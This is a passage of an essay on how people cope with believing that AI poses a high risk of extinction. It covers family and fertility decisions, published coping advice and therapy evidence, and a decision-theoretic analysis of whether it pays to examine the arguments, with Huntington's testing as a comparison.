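More than a quarter of the people in Greenberg's survey reported work-related relationship difficulties, but these could come from long hours as well as from disagreement about AI risk. The figure therefore can't show how often such disagreement damages or ends a relationship.

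Friends and relatives divided quickly after Coxon resigned. Patrece Lucas, a mental health counsellor in Detroit, sent her group chats a link to his television interview to support her view that people trust AI too much. She said in Hindustan Times' *America's great AI freakout has begun* that a few friends agreed, but others thought she was "the weird friend". People who were worried before September 2026 may have welcomed the change. Daniel Roher released a documentary about the dangers of AI that March and was disappointed by its impact, but after the resignation more of his friends and family rang to ask how bad he thought the risks were.

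Parents who are alarmed by AI don't all fear the same thing. Julie Scelfo, a mother of three who founded Mothers Against Media Addiction, wants to concentrate on harm that is already happening, especially to children's education and mental health. Parents who want phones out of the classroom may agree less than they expect with parents who want AI development stopped.

Parents also have to decide what to tell their children. Wise and her husband say little. One of their daughters became interested in extinction when she learned about dinosaurs, and used to look out of the window for asteroids. The family has occasionally talked about AI, but the children can't really imagine anything worse than the COVID pandemic. Wise thinks they feel more strongly about climate change and the loss of panda habitats because they have heard more about those from other people. Parents of teenagers may have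 less choice about whether to discuss AI. In September 2026 the teenage children of Rakesh Shah, a vice president at a cybersecurity company in Texas, brought up a "Matrix world" over dinner.

Wise has made small changes to family life. She tries to live as if life might be short, with more hugs and more travel, even when that means the children miss school. The family also got kittens. The children still go to school, partly because the pandemic convinced her that they wouldn't be happier at home. She doesn't want to leave them unprepared for an ordinary future because she wrongly expected a strange one.

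### From stated fears to actual births

These accounts can't show whether fear of catastrophe affects how many children people have. There are far more surveys on this question about climate change than about AI. In a 2024 study in *The Lancet Planetary Health*, 52% of 15,793 Americans aged 16 to 25 said that climate change made them hesitant to have children. This figure comes secondhand from hrnews1's *52% of Young Americans Say Climate Change Makes Them Hesitant*, an opinion newsletter that treats falling birth rates as a rational response to a frightening world.

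A 17-year-old can tell a researcher that she is hesitant to have children and still have three by 35, so reported hesitancy doesn't show that someone will have fewer children. In a 2023 YouGov survey, nearly a quarter of people in Britain aged 16 to 24 said that climate fears had made them willing to consider having fewer children than they would like, or that they had already decided to. The published figure combines these two very different answers.

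People who don't expect to have children usually give reasons other than AI. In a survey published in 2024, Pew Research Center asked 770 American adults under 50 who thought they were unlikely to become parents whether each of ten possible reasons was major, minor or irrelevant. Not wanting children was a major reason for 57%, and wanting to focus on other things was for 44%. But 38% said a major reason was concern about the state of the world other than the environment, which could include concern about AI.

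In *Most Americans who aren't having children don't want to*, the sociologist Philip Cohen (2026) concluded that personal preference is the main reason for not having children. He is probably right that preference ranks first, but that doesn't rule out an influence from fear. Respondents could choose several major reasons, and someone who thinks the world is getting worse may come to want children less. Fear would then be part of why she says she doesn't want them.

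Money probably affects more people's decisions about family size than any distant catastrophe does. In a survey of 3,000 Americans by Brigham Young University's Wheatley Institute and Deseret News, 43% said financial concerns limited the size of their family, The Independent reported. Another 41% said none of the listed factors affected them. A United Nations Population Fund survey of 14,000 adults found that one in five expected to have fewer children than they wanted. Space Daily's *A UN survey of 14,000 adults* (2026) lists cost, insecure work and fear of the future as the main obstacles.

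To tell whether such fears change births, researchers have to follow people long enough to see who has a child. The economists Nattavudh Powdthavee, Andrew Oswald and Ben Lockwood followed thousands of British adults who were childless at the start, and found that those committed to a green lifestyle were less likely to have children later. This is better evidence than a survey of intentions because it is based on actual births. But people live green lives for many reasons, and some may avoid having children to reduce their emissions. That motive is different from the fear for a child's future that comes with a high AI risk estimate. Green lifestyles may also appeal more to people who are already less interested in parenthood.

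Nuclear fear is a closer parallel, but national birth rates are crude evidence of its effect on family size. American women were having an average of about 3.7 children in 1957, a few years after the United States and the Soviet Union had tested hydrogen bombs, so a baby boom can occur even when people widely know that civilisation could be destroyed. The 1980s fit the idea that fear discourages births better. Between 1983 and 1989, as Americans' fear of a world war receded, the average number of children per woman rose from about 1.8 to 2.0. But the economy was also recovering from a deep recession, and many women who had postponed children in the 1970s were having them. Russett and Slemrod's telephone surveys linked each person's fear of war to that person's savings, and a study that did the same for births would be much more informative than these national averages.

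There seem to be no figures on whether a high AI risk estimate changes how many children people have or plan to have. The closest surveys are about general attitudes. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) is based on a June survey of 3,488 adults. Among those under 30, 73% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024. Many people already limit how many children they have because of money, so fear of unemployment from AI might affect births well before fear of extinction noticeably does.

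A survey of how fear of extinction affects decisions about having children would have to count people who have them sooner separately from people who postpone, because the two effects could cancel out in an average. National birth statistics won't settle whether high risk estimates change these decisions. If 5% of people of childbearing age held a high estimate, and a tenth of them had no children because of it, births would fall by about 0.5%, which is too small to distinguish from ordinary year-to-year variation.

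## Advice on coping, and what is known about whether it works

Most coping advice is meant to help people live with their risk estimates rather than question them. Writers on AI risk mostly discuss plans and attitude, while therapists are more likely to suggest spending less time on the subject.

### Carrying on with a normal life

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks AGI would very likely wipe out everything of value if people built it fairly soon. But in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023) he told readers to go on living a normal life, even if their p(doom) was very high.

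His reasons mostly concern what happens if the catastrophe comes late or never. An ordinary future is still possible, and a person who isn't ready for it will worry about being unprepared long before it arrives. Debt and exhaustion harm people within a few years, which is soon enough to matter even on the shortest timelines he had seen. Someone who has given up a great deal because of a forecast may also find it very hard to admit that the forecast was wrong.

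Mowshowitz doubts that giving up on the future would be enjoyable. He thinks people can spend a month, perhaps a year, living as if there were no tomorrow before it starts to feel empty. He still suggests giving somewhat more priority to fun and doing the most important things on a bucket list early. He accepts that people differ, and he is predicting his own reaction rather than reporting on people who have tried it.

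He also recalls that the RAND Corporation employees who planned American nuclear strategy didn't pay into their retirement accounts because they didn't expect to live long enough to need them. He thinks this was perhaps not so crazy, given how close the Cold War came to nuclear war. Still, any of them who did reach retirement would have needed the money.

The argument holds for most high estimates of risk. At a yearly risk of 2.2%, Maya has an 80% chance of being alive in ten years, with whatever debts and friendships she has by then. The argument is less useful for deciding which parts of a normal life to keep.

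Gretta Duleba, who was a therapist when she wrote *Another Way to Be Okay* (2023), expects so much upheaval that traditional career and retirement planning may not serve people well. She advises against doing all the work first and waiting decades for the reward. Instead, she suggests an even mix of work and play from now on, and giving up things one hates. Mowshowitz would agree about not postponing joy, but he wants people to keep building up assets, partly because money might be especially useful if AI changes everything and people survive.

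*Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* (Scammell and DivineMango, 2022) collects dozens of posts on coping. In one, a writer called Justis argues that AI risk shouldn't change most people's life plans very much. The philosopher Toby Ord had put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI this century at about 10%, and said he could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. Justis divided Ord's figure by five to get 2%, because broad predictions about the future so often fail. By comparison, an American's lifetime chance of dying in a car crash is about 1%, and of dying of cancer about 14%, and parents who know about such dangers still have children.

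This is really advice on lowering the estimate. Someone who still believes 30% after reading it gets little comfort from the comparison with car crashes. Dividing by five is also arbitrary, since an unreliable forecast can be too low as well as too high. Dividing Ord's implied 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe by five would give 18%. Justis admits that the method can't be applied to every possible outcome at once.

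Justis's remark about mood may be more useful. Justis's estimate of the risk feels higher at three in the morning, after two hours on LessWrong, than at eleven on a nice morning after a coffee. People who notice the same pattern in themselves can at least leave major decisions, such as what to do about a pension, until the daytime.

### Death with dignity

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published a post, partly in jest, announcing a new strategy for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called "Death with Dignity". He thought humanity would almost certainly not survive. He advised readers to try to improve humanity's chances, however slightly, and count each improvement as a gain in dignity, rather than set their hearts on survival.

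Yudkowsky measured dignity by the odds of survival, with one unit for each doubling. Raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% roughly doubles the odds, from 1:99 to 1:49, so it earns about as much dignity as raising the chance from 50% to 67%. This gives someone with almost no hope a goal she can still reach. If she has a single estimate of the chance of survival, it doesn't change which action she should choose, because the action that raises the chance most also earns the most dignity.

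Readers reacted in opposite ways. One said that seeing the post get so many votes made them feel they were going crazy, and didn't think the post would make them happier or more productive. Another concluded that nobody knew what to do and decided to try to solve alignment. A third said much the same, adding that they could no longer leave the problem to the experts. We can't tell from the comments which reaction was more common, because the readers the post discouraged most may have left.

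Jeffrey Ladish, whose reply Scammell and DivineMango also include, thought the title suggested a terminally ill patient who is at peace but no longer fighting. He preferred the card player's phrase "playing to your outs", which suggests someone still looking for a way to win. He said the two differed in connotation, not strategy, but the connotation may matter more to a person trying to get out of bed and work on the problem.

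Yudkowsky also warned against adopting optimistic assumptions on the grounds that nothing can be done if they are false. Rodriguez finds a mild version of this approach helpful. She told 80,000 Hours listeners that she feels sad about the futures in which nobody could have prevented a catastrophe, but acts as if she lives in one where her work can help. That is a sensible way to choose between jobs, but it becomes risky when someone combines several such assumptions. Suppose a researcher assumes that AI will advance slowly, that companies will cooperate and that a simple safety method will work. If each assumption has a one in four chance of being true and they are independent, the researcher is planning for a future with a one in 64 chance of happening.

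In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (late 2025), Yudkowsky described how he copes. He dislikes drama, reminds himself that the end of the world isn't about him, and has decided to stay sane. These methods offer little to someone who has already decided to stay calm but can't.

### Doing one's best and accepting the rest

Duncan Sabien's "A Way to Be Okay" suggests that people define victory as having done the best they could with what they had, so that their self-respect doesn't depend on the outcome. Extinction would still be a terrible loss, but it wouldn't mean they had failed.

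This could help someone like the content writer, who felt paralysed because she had no technical skills. It could be worse for someone who already feels guilty whenever she rests. One respondent to Greenberg's survey wrote that "no amount of work registers as enough", because the world's needs are effectively unlimited. A person who thinks that way will never feel she has done her best. Greenberg suggests she ask which moral standard she has broken and whether everyone ought to meet it. If the standard is an 80-hour week, she may decide she doesn't believe in it.

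Duleba wrote her essay alongside Sabien's and later, while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, turned much of it into a speech. In *For every ailment under the sun*, she says people need to separate what they can control from what they can't. She adds that existential risk is largely outside most people's control, and that those who refuse to accept this may become rigid and anxious, angry with everyone, or deeply depressed.

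Duleba accepts it by grieving deliberately. She pictures in detail the future she had hoped for, and reminds herself that it was only a prediction. She then thinks about the world she now expects, including the few differences that come as a relief. Rage, fear and sadness build until she wonders whether she can stand them, and then subside. Afterwards she stretches, drinks water, rests and gets on with her day. She has three children, and the thought that their lives might be cut short is so painful that she can barely breathe. But she has noticed that she can't physically sustain pain that intense for long.

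After grieving, people return to whatever they can influence, which doesn't have to involve AI. Duleba used to help people with relationship and sexual problems, and she explicitly gives her audience permission to do work like that. This may be welcome to someone like Ezra, whom every AI safety organisation rejected.

Not every reader found the essay enough. One reader thought its advice was probably right but said they were "still not okay". They envied their wife, who didn't know anyone held such beliefs, and decided to leave LessWrong. Another reader disagreed that acceptance has to involve grief, and described it as a single step in which a person says that all is well and moves on. Some people may be able to do that, but telling a frightened parent that acceptance takes one step is unlikely to help.

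Greenberg uses "acceptance" to mean that a person stops mentally fighting the fact that catastrophe is possible, while still doing everything she can to prevent it. He compares her to a patient who will probably die within a year but could survive if everything goes right. The patient can accept that she may die and still turn up for every treatment. If she denies the danger, she may skip treatment, and the thought of it may keep coming back anyway.

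He also explains acceptance as a change in what a person compares her life with. Someone with $7,000 feels awful if she had $10,000 and lost $3,000 to a scam, but delighted if she had $4,000 and received a $3,000 windfall. A person who stops treating a safe future as something she already owned may find the present easier to enjoy, although it is much harder to accept losing a future for one's children than losing $3,000.

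Even if action and acceptance are compatible in principle, they compete for time. Someone who treats AI risk as something she can't control will spend her evenings differently from someone who thinks she can help. Action doesn't reliably bring calm, although some people in Greenberg's survey said it had. One campaigner donated money, helped with AI safety projects and volunteered online, but became increasingly anxious for about a year. After breaking down in the shower one evening, the campaigner started a local group to protest against AI development, and began with leaflets because they seemed hard to get wrong.

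### Looking less

Jenny Matthews, one of the therapists who spoke to CBS News, advises people to watch how much they read about AI. She and her husband also suggest that people put time and energy into things they can control. For physical symptoms such as a tight chest, she recommends a grounding exercise in which people name five things they can see, four they can feel, three they can hear, two they can smell and one they can taste. This moves their attention from the imagined future to the room they are in.

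Greenberg himself goes further and subscribes to a service that sends him one news story a day. On many days he doesn't want to read even that. He realises that people who work on AI need more, so he advises them to choose a few trusted sources and ignore the rest. They can stop checking only if they are confident that they will hear about anything important. He guesses that at least 97% of frightening stories about AI remind readers of a danger they already know about.

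Checking the news can also be an attempt to rest. Greenberg suggests replacing it with another restful activity, such as walking the dog or ringing a friend, rather than with more work, which would leave the need for rest unmet. In a 2026 discussion of mental health in AI safety, one person suggested that people outside the field's main cities set a reminder to contact their representatives every month or two, delete Twitter and otherwise not think about AI too much.

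Duleba's advice to look directly at what one fears can be reconciled with these advisers' advice to look at it less. Duleba grieves for a limited time, lets the feeling run its course and stops. Someone who refreshes X 40 times a day never gets to the end of the feeling, because the next post interrupts it. A person could set aside a Sunday afternoon to grieve and give up the constant refreshing for the rest of the week.

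The harder disagreement is about people who want to stop looking at the risk completely. Mowshowitz thinks many people cut the information off from the rest of their minds and live as if the risk didn't exist. He says this has downsides for them and the world, but considers it much better than ruining one's finances or falling into despair. Another contributor to Scammell and DivineMango's collection, who writes as Ruby, cautions that any coping strategy should keep people in touch with reality, even when that is uncomfortable.

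### Valentine's exit

In "Here's the exit", the LessWrong author Valentine gave a more radical reason to stop thinking about AI risk. He thinks many people's terror of AI begins with an emotional pain that has nothing to do with AI. In his view, they distract themselves from the pain by thinking intensely about an external danger, and when they notice the pain, they take it as further evidence of that danger. Thinking harder about AI then works like a drink for an alcoholic, distracting them from the pain without resolving it. He recommends stopping, paying attention to the body and facing the original pain.

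He also offers a test based on the body's emergency response, which is useful when survival depends on what a person does in the next few minutes. If she is in that state when rushing around won't help, he thinks she has lost touch with reality. The test is reasonable for judging a racing heart, but it works poorly for concern in general. A woman who finds a lump in her breast doesn't need to act within minutes, but some fear may be what makes her ring the doctor.

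Valentine was describing his own history. He had tried to save the world for about a decade before he co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality. He writes that in 2020 he realised he had been using fear of the end of the world "like an addictive drug", and did his best to quit.

Some readers recognised themselves, and one said it would have been tremendously good advice for them in the past. Others believed AI would probably kill everyone but felt nothing like the state Valentine described. One reader agreed that frightened people often make bad decisions but objected that Valentine treated recovery as all or nothing, when people throughout history have done important work while still coming to terms with their emotions. Another agreed with this objection and added that a person could get as stuck in processing trauma as in working on AI risk. Valentine replied that he didn't expect people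 to heal completely before doing anything else, but he still thought those caught in this pattern had to see through it first.

Another reader complained that the argument could dismiss any concern. By the same reasoning, a baseball fan who cares about his team could be distracting himself from pain, and if he denies it, the denial can count as a symptom. The post gave one reader the helpless feeling that Valentine was trying to cure.

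A person could check one implication of Valentine's theory in her own case. If old pain causes her fear, good news about AI should bring only brief relief before she becomes just as frightened of something else, such as a pandemic. If AI is the cause, she should stay calmer for as long as the news holds up. Neither result would show whether her risk estimate is correct. Valentine accepts that a person can be frightened for reasons unrelated to AI and still be right that it is dangerous.

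### When weighing the evidence changes nothing

Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) is one of the most common treatments for anxiety. In one of its standard exercises, the client identifies the thought behind a fear and lists the evidence for and against it. For example, a man who is upset that a friend hasn't answered his text may be thinking that the friend no longer likes him. When he remembers that the friend had him round for dinner last week and is always slow to reply, he will probably feel better.

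Greenberg told 80,000 Hours that this exercise doesn't help people who have already thought hard about existential risk. They consider the evidence and conclude again that the danger is real. The exercise relieves a fear only if the fear is stronger than the evidence warrants, and the client and therapist disagree about whether it is. If the client puts the risk at 30% and the therapist at 1%, they may spend the session debating AI, which the client has probably read much more about. She may go home feeling that nobody understands, as Bella did. For someone like the content writer, who spent a month looking for a reassuring consensus, reviewing the evidence again could also reinforce the habit that is making her miserable.

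The exercise can still help with other thoughts that come with a high estimate. A client may believe that taking Saturday off endangers humanity, or that she couldn't bear another frightening headline. She and her therapist can test those beliefs without agreeing on p(doom).

Greenberg proposes asking what the fear is for. Constant vigilance prepares the body for drastic action and interferes with ordinary functions such as digestion. He notes that athletes training for the Olympics take days off, even if they care only about winning. So someone who cares only about preventing extinction has a reason to calm down even if the risk is large.

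Greenberg also uses the magic dial, an exercise from David Burns, a psychiatrist who helped to popularise CBT. The client imagines a dial that controls how much fear she feels and says where she would set it. Burns had noticed that patients sometimes resisted treatment because they thought the therapist wanted to reduce their fear to zero, which seemed wrong to them. The exercise can remove that objection, though it doesn't lower the fear itself. Rodriguez had been drawn to the idea that her fear was in proportion to the danger, but when Greenberg asked her about the dial, she said at once that she would turn it way down, though not to zero.

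Greenberg recommends behavioural activation, a treatment for depression, to people who feel hopeless. Depressed people often stop seeing friends and doing things they enjoy, which makes them feel worse, so they withdraw further. In behavioural activation, the client chooses an activity, predicts how much she will enjoy it, does it and then rates how much she enjoyed it. She can do this without first deciding whether life has meaning or humanity has a future. She usually enjoys the activity more than she predicted.

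Greenberg offers similar advice for talking to sceptical friends and relatives. Arguing about the facts tends to push people apart, but most friends can sympathise with someone who says her work frightens her. Rodriguez suspected that some of her friends would just find her strange.

He does challenge people who are certain of doom. He thinks they are overconfident, and that even a small chance of success leaves something worth doing. This is a fair argument against an estimate of 100%, but a person who puts the risk at 70% already agrees with it. Other writers try to make readers more hopeful with evidence. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, for example, has listed concrete reasons to think alignment may be less hopeless than it looks. Such arguments are worth hearing if they are sound, but if someone accepts them because she needs to sleep, the next alarming paper may undo their effect.

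### Which methods have been tested

Strong evidence supports behavioural activation. In a trial published in 2016, David Richards and colleagues randomly assigned 440 adults with depression to either behavioural activation from junior mental health workers or CBT from trained psychotherapists. A year later, the two groups had improved about equally.

Evidence also supports acceptance as a way of coping. In 2015 Jacqueline A-Tjak and colleagues pooled 39 randomised trials of acceptance and commitment therapy, which teaches people to accept painful thoughts while acting on their values. Patients given the therapy did better than those in control groups, but not reliably better than patients given established treatments. Greenberg and Duleba recommend something similar, but nobody has tested their versions.

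Most of this research concerns people whose fears are exaggerated or whose main problem is depression. Cancer survivors are a closer comparison, because they fear something that really might happen. In a trial published in 2017, Phyllis Butow and colleagues randomly assigned 222 survivors with a strong fear of recurrence to five sessions of a therapy called ConquerFear or to relaxation training. The ConquerFear therapists taught survivors to let worries pass without pursuing them, and to check for symptoms at a sensible rate instead of constantly. They didn't try to persuade survivors that the cancer wouldn't return. Fear fell more in the ConquerFear group, and the difference was still there six months later.

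Evidence from cancer survivors is the best reason to think that a person can become less afraid without changing her estimate of the risk. But a cancer survivor has a doctor who can tell her when her next scan is due, and nobody can offer a similar schedule for AI. A cancer survivor's family is also more likely to take the danger seriously.

Some experimental evidence supports taking a break from social media. In 2018 Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid a randomly chosen group of Americans to deactivate Facebook for four weeks. The group's wellbeing rose by about 0.09 of a standard deviation compared with people who stayed on, a small effect. They also knew less about the news. Someone who worries about AI may gain more from a break than the average Facebook user does, but would probably also miss some news.

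The rest of the advice is based mainly on experience. Burns developed the magic dial over decades with patients, and Duleba drew on her years as a therapist and her own grief. Mowshowitz, Sabien, Yudkowsky and Valentine reasoned from their own lives and those of people they knew. Their advice may still be good, but a method that suited its inventor can easily fail for a reader with a different temperament, as Scammell and DivineMango warn at the start of their collection.

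In Greenberg's survey, respondents who had tried each approach were most likely to name therapy, medication, and talking to friends and family as especially helpful. Many said they would advise newcomers to work at a sustainable pace, have friends outside the field, and act at the first signs of burnout, such as poor sleep. But people may forget to mention treatments they found useless, and those who take medication often start when they feel worst, so they would probably have improved somewhat without it.

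Many people don't seem to reach a professional. One coach who had worked with the effective altruism community for nearly five years had received perhaps a dozen inquiries outside conferences, and fewer than half of those people became clients. A directory for the community lists about 80 coaches and therapists, but one person who worked on AI safety and had searched for a therapist hadn't found the existing lists very helpful.

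### Rethink Wellbeing's group programme

Rethink Wellbeing, a non-profit founded in 2023, runs the best-documented programme for people in this community, the online CBT Lab. Groups of five to seven people meet with a trained volunteer for eight weekly 90-minute sessions and a final session in week 12. A clinical psychologist supervises the programme, which takes four to five hours a week including reading and practice. Grants cover the cost, but participants in the winter 2026–27 group pay a deposit, usually $200, which they get back if they attend eight of the nine sessions and complete the surveys.

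*Deliver mental-health outcomes similar to 1:1 psychotherapy* combines results from 160 participants between 2023 and 2025. Symptoms of anxiety and depression fell by 20–30%, and participants gained six to eight productive hours a week. Between 85% and 95% completed the programme.

Rethink Wellbeing collected these figures itself. According to *How the CBT Lab Amplifies Effective Altruists' Impact*, participants filled in a 30-minute survey that used common psychological questionnaires before the programme, and the organisation compared their answers with later ones. A paper it wrote with the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology was under peer review when applications opened for the 2026–27 programme. The organisation relies on donors, so it has an interest in good results. In its first year it told supporters it needed donations to survive beyond January 2024.

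The improvement may not be due to the programme. People tend to sign up when they feel unusually bad, and many would feel better three months later without help. Suppose someone's anxiety score averages 8, and she applies in a month when it is 10. A return to her average would be a 20% drop, the lower end of the reported improvement.

Rethink Wellbeing had no untreated control group, and participants chose their own format, so it describes the results as changes within individuals rather than effects of the programme. It adds that the changes are similar in size to those in randomised trials of similar courses. That makes a real benefit plausible, but a group that improved through chance and good timing could show changes of the same size.

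Rethink Wellbeing's registered trial, *Global Controlled Trial on Effects of an Online Self-Help Program*, compares CBT with Internal Family Systems (a therapy in which people talk to different parts of themselves), groups with pairs, and standard guidance with minimal guidance. These comparisons might show which version works better, but not whether any version is better than waiting.

The productivity figure needs particular caution because participants estimated their own hours after joining a programme that promised to make them more productive. Some may have reported the gain they thought they should have made. An extra eight hours is also a recovery for someone who used to stare at her screen all afternoon, but may be a symptom in someone who can't stop working.

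Participants came from the wider effective altruism community, and many may have had no fear of AI. In 2026 the organisation planned to make AI safety one of its main priorities for the next group. It could measure the programme's effect by randomly assigning applicants to start now or a few months later. If it also asked them for their p(doom) before and after, it could find out whether their distress fell while their estimates stayed the same.

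## What a person gains and loses by examining the arguments

If people can become less frightened without lowering their estimates, someone who hasn't examined the arguments has less to lose by doing so. She may also have something to gain, because people usually choose better when they know more. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that, under certain assumptions, a rational person never lowers the expected value of her choice by collecting evidence first, if collecting it has no downside of its own.

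### Why free evidence can't hurt on average

Suppose a student is choosing between a two-year course and a six-year one. The short course is worth 6 to her whatever happens. The long course is worth 10 if AI progress is slow, but nothing if AI takes over the profession before she qualifies. She thinks these two outcomes are equally likely, so the long course has an expected value of 5 and she picks the short one.

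An expert then offers her a free forecast. She thinks he is equally likely to predict slow or fast progress, and that either prediction has an 80% chance of being right. If he predicts fast progress, the long course is worth 2 on average, so she keeps to her plan. If he predicts slow progress, it is worth 8, so she switches. Before she hears the forecast, her expected value is (0.5 × 6) + (0.5 × 8) = 7, compared with 6 if she refuses to listen.

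She can't lose on average, because she could still choose the short course after either prediction. She abandons it only when the evidence makes the other course look better. Good's result has the same form for any number of options and any possible findings:

the sum, over all findings, of P(finding) × (value of the best option given that finding) ≥ value of the best single option.

On the left she chooses separately for each finding, and on the right she makes one choice for all of them. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare her to a government that can set a different tax rate in each state. It can do at least as well as it would with a single national rate, because it could always set the best national rate in every state. The two sides are equal if the same option is best whatever she finds, so evidence that couldn't change her decision is worth nothing.

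Good's guarantee holds only on average. There is a 10% chance that the expert wrongly predicts slow progress and the student spends six years on a worthless qualification, but even then, listening would have been the right decision.

*Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) shows that others had reached similar conclusions before Good, including the philosopher Frank Ramsey in an unpublished note and the logician Janina Hosiasson in 1931. But the result depends on assumptions that real people may not meet. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists dynamic consistency among them, which means that a person will later choose as she now plans to. Someone who plans to read about AI for an afternoon but is still checking X three months later doesn't meet that condition.

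Another difficulty is that many people can't honestly give an estimate more precise than 5% to 40%. Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that Good's theorem doesn't carry over to people with imprecise probabilities, given the plausible existing theories of how they should choose. Evidence can even widen the range, and a cautious person may then settle for an option she would have rejected before reading it.

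Ahmed and Salow also describe a case in which looking is reliably misleading. An unmarked clock has a single hand, which points in one of 60 directions. A person who glances at it can only narrow its position down to three neighbouring numbers. If the hand is at 53, she is left with 52, 53 and 54, so she thinks the number is probably even when it is odd. If the hand is at 52, she makes the opposite mistake. If she were offered a bet on odd and a bet on even, each of which costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins, she would buy the losing one every time.

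The example relies on a disputed account of what people learn from a rough glance. An ordinary reader of AI news may face a simpler problem. If she knows that a website shows her only the most frightening posts, she can in principle allow for that, but she may fail to when she is reading late at night.

### Adding the costs that Good left out

I. J. Good recommended looking at evidence only "provided that the cost is negligible", a condition Torsell quotes. Ahmed and Salow say evidence isn't free if it takes time or involves anything else the person counts as a cost. The arguments about AI risk take weeks to study properly, and believing them can hurt.

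The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that the proof assumes an option has the same value in a given situation whether or not the person has learned the evidence. This assumption leaves out the hurt that learning the evidence can cause. Under it, the two-year course is worth 6 to the student whichever forecast she hears. But if she learns that AI may well kill her family, she will take the same course and enjoy it less.

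The missing terms are easy to add. Let p be the chance that studying the arguments leaves a person with a high estimate. If it does, she gains G from better choices, suffers distress worth D, and benefits other people by B. Whatever she concludes, she spends time worth T. Looking pays if

p × (G − D + B) > T.

Suppose p is 20%, better choices are worth 10 weeks of ordinary life, the distress she risks is as bad as losing 15 weeks, and reading takes the equivalent of one week. Looking is worthwhile if 0.2 × (10 − 15 + B) is more than 1, so B must be more than 10. If she can do nothing for anyone else, B is 0 and she should expect to lose the equivalent of two weeks by looking.

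If coping methods reduce her distress from 15 to 4, the left side becomes 0.2 × (10 − 4) = 1.2 even when B is zero, so she gains slightly by examining the arguments. She could therefore reasonably refuse to examine them in a bad year and agree a year later, when she has a good therapist and some friends who take the subject seriously.

The gain of 10 may be too high for someone whose main decision is how much to save. In the two-period savings model, a person who ignores a 15% risk of dying before retirement loses the equivalent of only 0.3% of her income. If she ignores a 50% risk, she loses about 5.5%. Most of the value of better choices must then come from larger decisions, such as whether to have a child now or start a ten-year training programme.

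B varies far more between people. It was close to zero for the content writer who could see no way to help. For a skilled manager with a good chance of getting a job in AI safety, it could be very large, because even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction would save many lives on average. If she cares about those lives as much as her own, and her work reduces the risk at all, her distress hardly affects the total.

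The formula also includes distress only for people who end up with a high estimate, but someone who puts the risk at 3% can still lie awake picturing it. If the other 80% each suffered distress worth 1, the expected loss from examining the arguments would rise by 0.8, nearly as much as the loss from the time spent.

### People who already worry

Many people who haven't studied the arguments are already uneasy, and studying them might help. Suppose a woman's vague worry about AI already costs her 6. If she develops a high estimate, her distress rises to 15, which is only 9 more than before. There is also a 40% chance that she finds the arguments weaker than she feared and stops worrying, which gains her 6. With no benefit to others, looking is worth

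0.2 × (10 − 9) + 0.4 × 6 − 1 = 1.6.

She should examine the arguments, although a calm person with the same 20% chance of reaching a high estimate should not. But people who already worry may also suffer more if the arguments convince them. If her distress would rise to 25 instead of 15, examining the arguments is worth −0.4, and she would be better off not doing so.

A person who reasons correctly can't expect the arguments to raise her estimate of the risk on average, because if she did, she should have raised it already. Suppose she puts the risk at 10% and thinks there is a 20% chance that studying the arguments would take her to 40%. In the other 80% of cases, her estimate must fall to an average of 2.5%, so studying them will probably reassure her.

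Real readers don't always behave like this. At the Harvard event, the average estimate rose by about six points, though a strong argument can surprise a whole audience without anyone reasoning badly. The content writer looked for reassurance and came away more frightened. Even a fall from 10% to 2.5% may not comfort an anxious person who had never thought about the number before and now pictures the outcome clearly.

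### Testing for Huntington's disease

People with a family history of Huntington's disease face a similar choice, and researchers have studied them for decades. The disease gradually damages movement, thinking and mood, and doctors can't cure it. Each child of a parent with the disease has a 50% chance of inheriting the faulty gene. A blood test can detect the gene long before symptoms appear.

Most people at risk of Huntington's disease don't take the predictive test. *Psychological interventions for individuals affected by Huntington's disease* gives estimates of uptake from 17.4% to 24%. The lower figure comes from *22 Years of predictive testing for Huntington's disease* (Baig, Strong and colleagues, 2016), which collected the results of 9,407 tests at 23 British centres. About 45% of the people who started with a 50% risk turned out to carry the gene. The most common reason for taking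 the test, given in 70.5% of cases, was to reduce uncertainty.

*Huntington's disease*, a guide for hospital doctors, attributes the low uptake mainly to the lack of a treatment that changes the course of the disease. It also notes that British insurers may ask for the test result for cover above £500,000. According to *Non‐Directiveness and Authenticity in the Predictive Genetic Clinic*, people also refuse the test because they worry about the effect on their children, fear a bad result or simply prefer not to know. Slovak respondents in *Psychosocial Impact of Huntington's Disease and Incentives to Improve Care* feared stigma and learning something they could never unlearn.

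People who take the test usually cope better than one might expect. *Do Attachment Style and Emotion Regulation Strategies Indicate Distress in Predictive Testing?* followed 98 people who took tests for Huntington's or one of two other inherited brain diseases. They filled in a questionnaire on psychological symptoms, scored from 0 to 4, once before the test and twice after.

| Median distress score | Before the test | First follow-up | Last follow-up |
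|---|---|---|---|
| Carriers (33 people) | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Non-carriers (65 people) | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

The two groups differed by a statistically significant amount only at the last follow-up. The carriers' median was then just 0.03 above where it had started, and most of the difference came from the non-carriers feeling better. But with only 33 carriers, the study could easily have missed a few people who did very badly.

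Severe reactions are rare, but they do happen. *A Worldwide Assessment of the Frequency of Suicide, Suicide Attempts* collected reports on 4,527 people who had taken the Huntington's test. Of these, 44 (0.97%) later killed themselves, attempted suicide or went into a psychiatric hospital. All five who died by suicide already had signs of the disease, which can itself cause depression, so the test result may not have been the reason. The count may also be too low, because it came from questionnaires sent to testing centres, which may never hear what happened to people who stopped attending. *Psychosocial Impacts of Huntington's Disease on Individuals, Relatives and Family Systems* also cites research that found hopelessness or suicidal thoughts after testing, and distress among partners.

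The best evidence that learning one's risk can be easier than remaining uncertain comes from a Canadian study that Sandi Wiggins and colleagues published in 1992. They followed 135 people at risk of Huntington's disease. After a year, those who had received a clear result, whether it raised or lowered their estimated risk, were less depressed than those who had declined the test or received no clear answer. Researchers hadn't yet found the gene, so the test tracked nearby stretches of DNA, and even a clear result left some uncertainty.

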